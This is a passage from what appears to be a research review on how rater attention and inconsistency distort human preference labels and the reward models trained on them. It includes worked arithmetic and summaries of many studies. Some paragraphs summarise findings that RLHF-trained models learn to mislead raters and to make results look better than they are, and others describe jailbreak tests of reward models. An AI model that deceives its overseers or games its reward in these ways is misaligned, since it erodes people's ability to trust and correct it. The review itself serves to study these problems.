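PRISM reports 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items that the same person had rated. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, the set of harmfulness scores described earlier, 16.7% of the paired scores for differently worded prompts with the same meaning were more than 30 points apart. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. The paper attributes this to the wording. The rater may also have failed to understand the more technical version, which would be a change in perception rather than in weights.

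Removing the most inconsistent raters, who tended to give lower harm scores, flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But removing any large group of raters would flip some close votes, so these flips can't all be due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

The type of content that people rate inconsistently offers some evidence about the cause. A shift in weights can cause inconsistency only when there are competing considerations to weigh, whereas people can lack an opinion about any item, even a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, meaning the person had no real opinion, but they had used the content to decide which responses were non-attitudes. An independent test would need to estimate a person's weights more than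 once.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this for a different kind of judgment. Their participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and expected years of life gained. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session.

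On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice about 6% to 20% of the time. They changed it least when nearly all the features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features conflicted. Shifting weights would produce this pattern, but so would fixed weights with some random error, because random error is most likely to change an answer when the choice is close.

The researchers therefore estimated each person's weights separately for each session. For 153 people, both the answers and the fitted weights were relatively unstable. Their weights seemed to shift greatly over the sessions, but the measure of this shift adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow, even if the only cause is error in estimating the weights.

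Two other results are harder to explain as estimation error. When a person's sessions were further apart, the models fitted to them gave slightly less similar predictions of which patient the person would choose (the correlation between similarity and time apart was −0.12). In two groups totalling 196 people, the weights also became concentrated on fewer features over time. This is good evidence that weights shift within individuals. Keswani and colleagues can't tell whether people got tired and concentrated on what they cared about most, or worked out what they cared about as they went.

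### When raters miss the mistakes

A rater who weighs accuracy consistently can still reward a false answer if they don't notice it is false. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed how an answer's tone can contribute to this. They told language models to write some answers in a confident, authoritative tone and others in a cautious, uncertain one. One group of people scored the overall quality of the answers, another marked their errors, and a third judged how assertive they were. The researchers carefully checked some of the answers themselves.

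The raters who marked errors missed some factual mistakes overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They marked more errors in cautious answers than in answers the model gave without special instructions, although the researchers' own checks found fewer errors in the cautious ones. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This doesn't show which caused which, but the missed errors suggest that confidence makes an answer seem more accurate.

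Hosking and colleagues also tried to estimate weights by testing how well the errors one group marked predicted the quality scores another group gave. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The group marking errors missed some, so the low weight on factual errors may partly reflect poor detection. Raters also had trouble separating one quality from another. When the researchers paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt, raters marked the answer as less factual, although they were told to judge its facts regardless of the prompt.

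Later work suggests that people don't always reward strong opinions. PRISM-X found no link between taking a clear position and ratings after accounting for length and the other traits. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because taking a position is different from sounding confident.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared preferences across seven datasets without choosing the attributes in advance. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model generated a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", from pairs with high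 values on it. The researchers kept a description only if it also matched the feature on new pairs. Finally, they estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

The features captured about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model achieved. Some of the preferences depended heavily on the dataset:

- On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, in which raters compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14.
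- On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer raised the chance of winning by 8 points. In PRISM, stating definitive opinions lowered it by 8.
- Reddit users also favoured informal language and jokes, which raters in PRISM and HH-RLHF disliked.

These reversals can't show that anyone's weights shifted, because the datasets involve different people, prompts, answers and instructions. A pooled weight can also be misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, even though 75% of the raters described themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist. Movva and colleagues read the conversations and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model that learned to penalize the topic in general would give lower scores to answers for people who had asked about it.

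The researchers also tested overriding the votes by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which users had most clearly favoured unsafe answers over refusals. A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. After the relabelling, it scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the rest of the test. This shows that the original labels had made the reward model less safe, but not that the voters were inattentive, since some may have wanted the answers they voted for.

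Movva and colleagues also measured differences between individuals in Community Alignment. People disagreed most about paragraphs versus bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's preference on this feature from 16 conversations improved predictions by about one percentage point on a standard measure of accuracy. This fits with the PRISM weights, where how much people liked lists varied from person to person but hardly at all across one person's conversations.

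### Which results show a shift within one person?

Only some of these studies compare a person with themselves, and fewer still estimate that person's weights more than once.

| Evidence | What changes between the ratings compared | Does it show one person's weights shifting? |
|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues, repeated sessions | The session | Yes, but for kidney patients |
| Chen and colleagues, variation between conversations | The conversation | Suggestive, but qualities they didn't measure could look like shifts |
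| Chen and colleagues, topic and prompt length | The request, and partly the person | Probably in part |
| Kirk and colleagues, ratings and rankings | The response format | It shows inconsistency, with little sign of new weights |
| Ghafouri and colleagues, repeated or reworded items | The occasion or wording | It shows inconsistency, but they didn't estimate weights |
| Bansal and colleagues, scores and choices | The format, and possibly the person | No |
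| Hosking and colleagues, assertive answers | The answer's tone | No, it shows a change in perceived accuracy |
| Movva and colleagues, seven datasets | People, prompts, answers and instructions | No |

### Does strain change what raters reward?

None of these studies follows paid raters over weeks of work, when Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect a shift. They propose that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user without conditions and delay any practical advice. They reason that people judge an answer partly by how it makes them feel, and that distress increases the need for comfort. The evidence for strain comes mostly from content moderators, who have reported heavy exposure to violent and abusive material with little support. Nobody has shown that people who compare chatbot answers work under the same conditions, or that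 such conditions change their choices.

The hypothesis leads to five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing content, but only AI companies and their vendors hold the records needed to test this. Other predictions are about finished models, so outsiders can test them. For example, emotional validation should be strongest in answers about trauma or loneliness and close to normal in answers to neutral questions. But a model could behave this way for reasons unrelated to its raters' state, such as a developer's instructions to be warm in exactly those cases.

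The proposed audit of preference data would therefore look for changes over time. With rater identities and timestamps, researchers could check whether choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many raters change at once, for instance when the share of sensitive prompts jumps. They would have to account for changes in topic, in the models being compared and in the instructions. If choices stayed stable after these adjustments, the hypothesis would lose support. PRISM identifies its raters, but it has only about six conversations per person, too few to reveal the effects of long exposure.

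## What does a reward model learn from labels given under shifting attention?

A reward model whose input omits what shifted a rater's attention learns a blend of the rater's judgments under each set of weights. In the first section's example of an accurate answer A and a clear answer B, A's total is 0.10 below B's under equal weights and 0.14 above it when accuracy has a weight of 0.8. If the log odds of picking A are 5 times the difference between A's total and B's, the rater picks A with probability 0.38 in the first context and 0.67 in the second. When the two contexts are equally common, the pooled probability is 0.52, which is closer to a tie than the probability in either context.

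*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label doesn't record which attributes decided it, and so describes training as relying on patterns across similar examples. Those patterns can't reveal a context that the model never sees. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) presents the extreme case, a synthetic dataset of over 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses under another context. Without the context, no model can do better than chance on these pairs.

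### When averaging works

In the two-answer example, the rater's mean weight on accuracy is 0.65. This weight would give A a lead of 0.10 in log odds, and the pooled labels give it a lead of 0.09. The two values are close because the curve that turns log odds into probabilities is almost straight near an even split. They differ more when the rater is more decisive.

| Log odds per unit of difference | Chance of A, equal weights | Chance of A, accuracy-heavy weights | A's lead from pooled labels | A's lead from mean weights |
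|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the rater almost always picks B in one context and A in the other. The pooled labels then reflect little more than how common each context is, and not that A wins by a larger margin than B does.

Evidence from real choices suggests that a single model fitted to pooled data can recover people's average weights fairly well. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reanalysed 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They estimated each person's weights on money and delay, averaged them, and compared the result with a single model fitted to everyone's choices. The two sets of weights were only about 7 degrees apart in direction. If the true weights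 were equal, an error of that size would make one look about a quarter larger than the other, and more data didn't remove the error. The weights in this study differed between people rather than between contexts, but pooling treats both kinds of difference the same way.

Averaging becomes less reliable when contexts go with particular kinds of answer. Suppose raters give accuracy a weight of 0.8 when they are careful and 0.5 when they are hurried, and half the labels come from each state. If careful raters mostly see pairs that differ by 0.1 on accuracy, and hurried raters see pairs that differ by 0.3, the fitted weight is about

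(0.8 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.3²) / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.53

instead of 0.65. (This assumes small log odds and differences in clarity that are unrelated to those in accuracy.) Pairs with larger differences influence the fit more, so the hurried labels count nine times as much as the careful ones.

A shift that many raters share causes a different problem, because it moves the mean itself. If the accuracy-heavy weights are the intended ones but 60% of labels come from the equal-weights context, the mean weight on accuracy is 0.62. That is just below the 0.625 at which the preferred answer flips, so the reward model scores B higher. The model has learned the mean correctly, but the intended weights favor the other answer.

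### Ranking by average wins

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, including a rater's identity, mood, instructions and attention. They prove that when raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others.

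A third answer shows why this matters. Answer C is very clear but mostly wrong, with 0.2 for accuracy and 1.0 for clarity. For the more decisive rater, whose log odds are 10 times the difference in totals, the chances are:

| | Equal weights | Accuracy-heavy weights | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| A beats C | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| B beats C | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

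A wins a majority against both other answers and has the highest total under the mean weights. But its average chance of winning is 0.670, and B's is 0.675, so the reward model puts B very slightly ahead. A beats C by the most in the accuracy-heavy context, but B also beats C there nearly every time, so A's larger lead adds few wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that there are cases like this, where every majority agrees with the average utility but the fitted ranking doesn't.

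They also give a condition under which the ranking is safe. The noise that hidden context adds must be independent across answers and have the same distribution for each. A shift in attention usually breaks this condition. When the rater in the example starts to favour accuracy, that one change raises A's total by 0.15 and lowers B's by 0.09 and C's by 0.24.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the effect of pooling labels collected under two sets of instructions. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

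| Training labels | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with raters on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. The raters had followed their instructions, but the reward model's input didn't indicate which instructions applied to which label.

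Ranking by average wins also makes the result depend on which answers developers compare. Without C, the same labels put A ahead of B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first, even with unlimited data.

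In another of their examples, some users strongly prefer long summaries, some strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. A rater who wants a long summary of a contract and a short one of a news story could similarly teach a model to write medium ones, if the model couldn't tell the two requests apart.

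How much value this loses depends on the case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derive a worst-case bound, which Echenique and colleagues restate for methods that use only choices. When the log odds of choosing one answer over another are 5 times the difference in utility, the best answer for some populations has about 2.5 times the average utility of the one the method picks. At 10 times, the ratio is about 5. The money choices suggest that the loss in ordinary cases can be much smaller.

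### Attention as a multiplier and a push

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing proposes a simple equation for the part of hidden context that comes from limited attention:

log odds = η + β × Δ*

Here Δ* is the true difference in value between the two answers, defined as the difference in their deliberative rewards. The attention multiplier β determines how much of that difference is reflected in the label. The default term η is a bias towards one answer regardless of its value, such as a habit of picking whichever comes first.

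The equation is based on economic models of rational inattention, in which people weigh the effort of taking in information against the payoff from a better choice. If each unit of information reduces the payoff by κ, the best trade-off gives log odds equal to a constant plus the payoff difference divided by κ. So β is 1/κ, and it is larger when information takes less effort to absorb. Xing treats the equation as a simplified description of raters because the economic model produces it exactly only under special assumptions.

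The equation separates two reasons why raters might split almost evenly. If the true difference is 0.1 and β is 5, the log odds are 0.5 and raters pick the better answer 62% of the time. If the true difference is 5 and β is 0.1, they also pick it 62% of the time. The first pair is hard because the answers are close in value, and the second because raters have trouble seeing the difference. A standard reward model scores the better answer slightly higher, by the same amount, in both pairs.

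Attribute weights fit into this equation too. Let d be the list of differences between two answers, one for each attribute, and let w* be the weights the rater would use after full deliberation. The true difference is then w* · d, where the dot means multiplying each weight by its difference and adding the results. Any set of weights that the rater uses in practice can be split into two parts:

weights in this context = β w* + u

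log odds = β (w* · d) + u · d = β Δ* + η

The first part scales the true difference, and the second acts as a default term.

Suppose the accuracy-heavy weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are the deliberative ones, but the rater uses equal weights. With log odds of 5 times the difference, the weights in practice are 2.5 and 2.5, which is 5 × (0.8, 0.2) plus (−1.5, 1.5). A leads by 0.3 on accuracy and trails by 0.5 on clarity, so the true difference is 0.14. The first part contributes 5 × 0.14 = 0.70 in favour of A. The second contributes −1.5 × 0.3 − 1.5 × 0.5 = −1.20. The total is −0.50, which gives A the same chance of 0.38 as before. (Other splits give the same total, which is one reason why labels alone can't reveal β.)

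When fatigue makes a rater less sensitive to differences on every attribute, β falls but u stays at zero. As in the generalized context model, a choice can reverse only if the relative weights change, which makes u nonzero.

A reward model can still fit the labels well despite a push of this kind. If u is the same for every pair, then u · d is the difference between one number for A and one for B, and the model can add those numbers to its scores. Xing gives the example of a general liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Labels from raters who always overweight clarity can therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and still produce the wrong scores. Scores stop fitting the labels when attention varies from one pair to the next.

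### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Variation in attention between pairs can reverse a ranking even without a default term. In an example by Xing, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Labelers attend much more closely to B against C than to the other pairs, which could happen if B and C were worded almost identically, so that a mistake in C stood out.

| Pair | True difference | β | Log odds in the labels | Log odds after fitting |
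|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e | −2e/3 |
| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e | 8e/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 10e/3 |

The letter e stands for a small positive number. In all three pairs, most raters pick the better answer.

Bradley–Terry fitting chooses scores for which each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When log odds are small, the chance of winning is about one half plus a quarter of the log odds, so the log odds themselves must balance. With C's score fixed at 0, and a and b standing for the scores of A and B, the conditions are

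for A: (a − b) + a = e + e

for B: (b − a) + b = −e + 5e

The first gives b = 2a − 2e. Putting this into the second gives 3a = 8e, so a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3. The reward model ranks B above A.

The reversal occurs even at e = 0.4, where raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The exact fit scores B about 0.12 higher than A, so it predicts that raters will pick A over B only 47% of the time. The Borda count also ranks B above A, because B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%.

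### The cycle condition

Scores can reproduce a set of log odds exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If each one is a difference between two scores, the sum from A to B to C and back to A is

(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares this to exchange rates. If every good has a single price, a trader who swaps one good for a second, the second for a third and the third for the first ends up with what they started with. If the trader can make a profit this way, no single set of prices explains the rates.

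In the three-answer example, the loop adds up to e + 5e − e = 5e. The fit removes this surplus by subtracting an equal share, 5e/3, from each step. A led B by only e, so the strong result between B and C reverses their order and leaves A behind B by 2e/3.

The cycle condition is stricter than requiring that preferences not be circular. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) studies a version of that requirement: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must also beat C at least half the time. The three-answer example meets this condition, so a search for circular majorities would find no problem.

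Jiang and colleagues note that cycles needn't be mistakes, and that even one person can produce them by judging on several criteria. Pooling labels from different contexts can produce them too. In the earlier example with the clear but inaccurate answer C, each context's labels fit their own set of scores perfectly, but the pooled log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.14 + 2.04 − 1.42 = 0.76. A nonzero sum means that no single set of scores can explain the pooled labels, but it doesn't identify the cause.

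### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Xing tested the cycle condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena. The items were chatbots rather than individual answers. Xing excluded ties and any pair of chatbots with fewer than 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots.

The measure was cyclic energy, the share of the squared log odds, weighted by the number of votes, that remains unexplained after fitting the best scores. Some is always left over by chance, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which the Bradley–Terry model was exactly true. Their cyclic energy averaged 2.5%, while that of the real votes was 4.2% (p = 0.008). For comparison, the three-answer example has 31%.

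The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit for a yes-or-no label. Near an even split, that loss corresponds to a typical error of about 3 percentage points in the predicted chance of winning. Part of the loss is sampling noise, and a rough correction for it reduces the loss to 0.0013 bits, which corresponds to an error of about 2 points.

The result depends on how the analysis treats ties, which made up 31% of the original votes. Counting each tie as half a win for both chatbots weakened the evidence to p = 0.06, and the result was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with fewer votes. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which can create cycles even if nobody's attention varies from pair to pair. For example, one chatbot might be better at code and another at poetry. The test is therefore weak evidence of shifting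 attention, though it is reasonable evidence that a single score per chatbot doesn't fully explain the votes.

Older Arena votes also seem to contain circular majorities. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists three early chatbots whose win rates break the weaker condition that Toyoda studies, although one chatbot still beat all the others in the comparison. Win rates based on few votes can form a circle by chance.

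### Near-copies are easier to compare

A much larger analysis suggests a different explanation for the cycles. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots. Votes between related chatbots were more lopsided than the chatbots' scores predicted, even after accounting for how votes between unrelated chatbots compared with those predictions. For two versions of the same chatbot, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as expected (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). They were 1.26 times as large for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times as large for other chatbots from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other chatbots implied 60.3%.

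Bakshi and colleagues argue that this is the opposite of what limited attention predicts, because near-copies should be harder to tell apart. Their explanation is that when two answers share most of their content, the shared part cancels out and the vote depends on the few details that differ, whereas matters of taste add noise when the answers are unrelated.

This counts against the idea that the cycles come from people struggling to tell similar chatbots apart. Xing's equation is still consistent with this result, because it allows any pattern of multipliers, including a larger β for near-copies. Shared wording could make a difference easier to notice, as in the example of B and C. But because the equation fits either pattern, the Arena votes give it little support.

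Ties complicate this result too. Voters called 44% of comparisons between versions a tie, compared with 35% between unrelated chatbots. Counting ties as half wins reduced the figure for versions from 1.37 to 1.19. In newer votes, the effect was still present when each chatbot's score could vary across 20 prompt topics, so differences between broad topics probably don't fully explain it.

Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that reward models have the same problem, because an Arena score describes a chatbot across all prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Training data often mixes pairs of answers from the same model, which are about as similar as answers get, with pairs from different models. If raters are more decisive about same-model pairs, the mixture could create the uneven multipliers of the three-answer example. On the Arena leaderboard itself, correcting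 for related chatbots barely changed the order.

### Small average errors and hidden differences

An error of 2 or 3 percentage points means that the scores fit the votes fairly well, but they may still not match the deliberative reward. When raters consistently overlook a flaw, for example, their labels contain no cycles and fit a single set of scores that penalizes the flaw too little.

Suppose a subtle safety flaw should lower an answer's log odds by 3, so that fully informed raters would choose an otherwise equal answer over it 95% of the time. If β is 0.1, raters choose the other answer 57% of the time, and the reward model learns to subtract only 0.3 for the flaw. If a confident tone adds 0.5, a confident answer with the flaw scores 0.2 higher than a plain answer without it. In the idealized training stage from the first section, with a penalty strength of 0.1, that lead multiplies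 the odds of producing the flawed answer rather than the plain one by exp(2), or about 7. Such pairs could be so rare that they hardly affect the average fit, but training would still make the overrated answers more likely.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a related result for raters who see only part of what an AI system does. Training on their feedback favours behaviour that looks good to them. Compared with a system that behaves as well as possible, the trained system makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or does both.

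*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training increased how often people approved of a model's answers, but not necessarily how often the answers were correct. People also accepted substantially more wrong answers after the training. The experiments don't show whether people neglected to check for mistakes or checked and missed them, so they can't establish whether attention shifted. When models trained on the intended reward were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the main problem was the imperfect reward used in training.

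## Can a shift in attention be told apart from a difference in preference?

A rater who picks the clearer of two answers over the more accurate one may care about clarity, or may care more about accuracy but not have given it enough attention. The previous section's arithmetic fits both explanations. If a rater's choices follow weights of 2.5 on accuracy and 2.5 on clarity, those may be the weights the rater wants. The rater may instead want weights of 4 and 1, which a shift in attention changed by −1.5 and +1.5. Every label has the same probability in both cases.

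With enough labels, and good measurements of accuracy and clarity, a researcher could estimate the two weights of 2.5 and notice if they changed between contexts. But telling whether attention or preference had changed takes other information.

### Different rewards, same choices

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing proves that this problem affects any set of comparisons in which log odds equal a multiplier times the true difference, plus a push. In this example, two sets of rewards for answers A, B and C, each with its own multipliers, lead to identical choices:

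| Pair | Log odds in the labels | Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 | Rewards of 6, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | difference 1 × multiplier 0.5 | difference 5 × multiplier 0.1 |
| B over C | 1.0 | difference 1 × multiplier 1.0 | difference 1 × multiplier 1.0 |
| A over C | 1.2 | difference 2 × multiplier 0.6 | difference 6 × multiplier 0.2 |

If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, A is slightly better than B and raters see the difference fairly well, but if they are 6, 1 and 0, A is far better and raters barely notice. A developer can't tell from the labels which is true, even though the answer would matter a great deal if B contained a subtle safety flaw.

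Both sets of rewards put the answers in the same order, because without pushes the true rewards must rank every pair the way the majority does. If pushes are possible, the true rewards no longer have to match the majority. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, which make A the worst answer, fit the same labels if every multiplier is 1 and the pushes are 1.5 towards A over B, 2.0 towards B over C and 3.2 towards A over C. A bigger reward model or a larger sample would not help tell these accounts apart, because they all fit the labels perfectly.

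Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove something similar in *From Observation to Intervention* for people who learn from experience. In their model, a person repeatedly picks an option, sees it succeed or fail, and sometimes misperceives the result. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and the person misreads a quarter of all results. The person then sees success rates of 65% and 45%, and behaves exactly like someone with perfect perception whose options actually succeed at those rates. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which person it is.

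### What more labels can and can't settle

A single pair has three unknowns (the true difference, the multiplier and the push), but the chance of picking A depends only on the log odds that they produce together. Doubling the true difference and halving the multiplier, for example, leaves that chance unchanged. The information matrix, which summarizes how precisely data can estimate several unknowns, therefore has rank one, meaning that the labels can be used to estimate only one independent combination of the three. Even a million labels on the same pair would only give a very precise estimate of the log odds.

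If raters paid the same attention to every pair and nothing but the rewards pushed them toward either response, we could recover all the rewards from the labels, up to a common scale. The lopsided Chatbot Arena votes between related chatbots suggest that this assumption is too strong.

Low attention also makes labels much less informative when the multiplier is known. Suppose there is no push, and a researcher wants to know which of two answers is better, with a chance of error of at most a. If the true difference is δ, the number of labels n must satisfy

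n ≥ 4(1 − 2a)² / (β²δ²)

With a = 0.05 and δ = 1, the minimum is about 3 labels when β is 1 and 324 when β is 0.1. A simple majority vote would need about 11 labels in the first case and 1,080 in the second. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label, settling the second case by majority vote would cost over $1,000. Helping raters see the difference is likely to be cheaper. If better tools doubled β from 0.1 to 0.2, the minimum would fall from 324 labels to 81.

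The bound also assumes no push. At a β of 0.1, a push of 0.2 towards the worse answer would make most raters pick it, and collecting more labels would not change that.

In the standard model, a label is most informative when raters are evenly split. Xing shows that the information also depends on β squared, so at a β of 0.1, a label on an evenly split pair carries a hundredth of the information about the true difference that it would at a β of 1. A developer who collects more labels on evenly split pairs because they seem most informative may be paying mostly for random answers.

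### Preferences and irrationality in general

Behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants, and ratings are one case of this problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. It shows that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer might want long answers, might have no preferences and pick long answers by reflex, or might want short answers and reliably choose the opposite.

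Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for the simplest explanation can't resolve this ambiguity. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a description of a rater makes it barely longer, so simplicity can't rule out a rater who does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex than these odd ones, because it has to record which habits are mistakes. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

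This second argument is less certain, and they present its conclusion as a conjecture. A sensible account of a person may be complex and still be the shortest one that generates their behaviour. Even then, simplicity would not distinguish a rater's preferences from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the task can be done. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions would be enough to tell preferences from mistakes.

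Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to separate biases from preferences in simulated people moving around a small grid. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Learning the person's biases worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that learned them planned poorly enough to cancel out the benefit. That problem may be smaller for ratings, where a person makes one choice per pair and a multiplier and a push might be enough to model that choice.

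A pair with a known better answer, such as two copies of an answer with an error planted in one, is the equivalent for raters of a task with a known goal. A developer could estimate the multiplier and push from such pairs and apply the estimates to other pairs. This works only if planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

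Another approach is to specify the form of the bias in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this for false beliefs and for a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and infers preferences and biases together. Even then, a few observed actions often fit several sets of preferences.

If a person might have considered only the option they picked, attention alone can explain any choice, as *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2022) reanalysed an experiment with a standard model that allows this possibility, and could recover no preferences for 63% of the participants. Adding the assumption that everyone compared at least two options before choosing revealed some preferences for every participant. On average, it revealed 9 of the 45 possible comparisons,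 about a third of what full attention would have revealed. The stricter model still fitted more than 99% of the participants who had fitted the original one.

Raters who see only two answers probably look at both, so the harder question is which attributes they considered. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) analyses two models in which people notice each attribute with some probability. In both, choices uniquely determine these probabilities and the person's ranking on each attribute. But the researcher has to observe choices that involve one attribute at a time, including whether people take or decline an option when it is the only one available. Ordinary comparisons of AI answers don't isolate single attributes or show whether a rater would decline an answer offered alone.

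### Response times

Raters' response times are nearly free to collect, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes, and they can separate some explanations that labels can't. In a simple version of the earlier drift-diffusion model, call the average speed of the evidence the drift and the total that triggers a choice the threshold. If the noise has a standard size,

log odds = 2 × threshold × drift

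average time = (threshold / drift) × tanh(threshold × drift)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. A threshold of 1 with a drift of 0.5 gives log odds of 1, and so does a threshold of 2 with a drift of 0.25. The labels are the same, but decisions take four times as long on average in the second case. Combining times with choices can therefore distinguish a careful rater who sees weak evidence from a hasty one who sees stronger evidence.

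Xing examined the value of response times using a perceptual experiment by Tavares and colleagues. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference in closeness was known on every trial. A single label carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, compared with 0.035 bits for a response time. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

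Each step of difference raised the log odds of a correct choice by between 0.45 and 2.70, depending on the person. For the smallest difference, these slopes correspond to choosing correctly about 61% and 94% of the time. Because the slopes reflect effort and eyesight as well as attention, they show that multipliers can differ greatly between people, but they don't show why they do.

Xing's recommendation to use response times to tell a near-tie from a large difference that raters can't see seems too optimistic. The drift depends on both the size of the difference and how well the person perceives it, so a large difference perceived poorly can produce the same choices and times as a small one perceived clearly. Response times tracked the size of the difference in the experiment because people could see the bars. A rater who never notices a false citation would probably take as long as if the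 citation were correct. Also, 0.035 bits is very little information for a single judgment, even before accounting for how long answers of different lengths take to read.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times for a related purpose, to help a model infer a new rater's weights from a few examples without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer model can fail at this even with unlimited labels, and that adding response times fixes the problem under an assumed model of how people decide. But the failure comes partly from the one-layer model's design. If a rater's weights are constant and the attributes are known, an ordinary regression on enough of that rater's labels would recover the weights.

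### Where raters look and what they read

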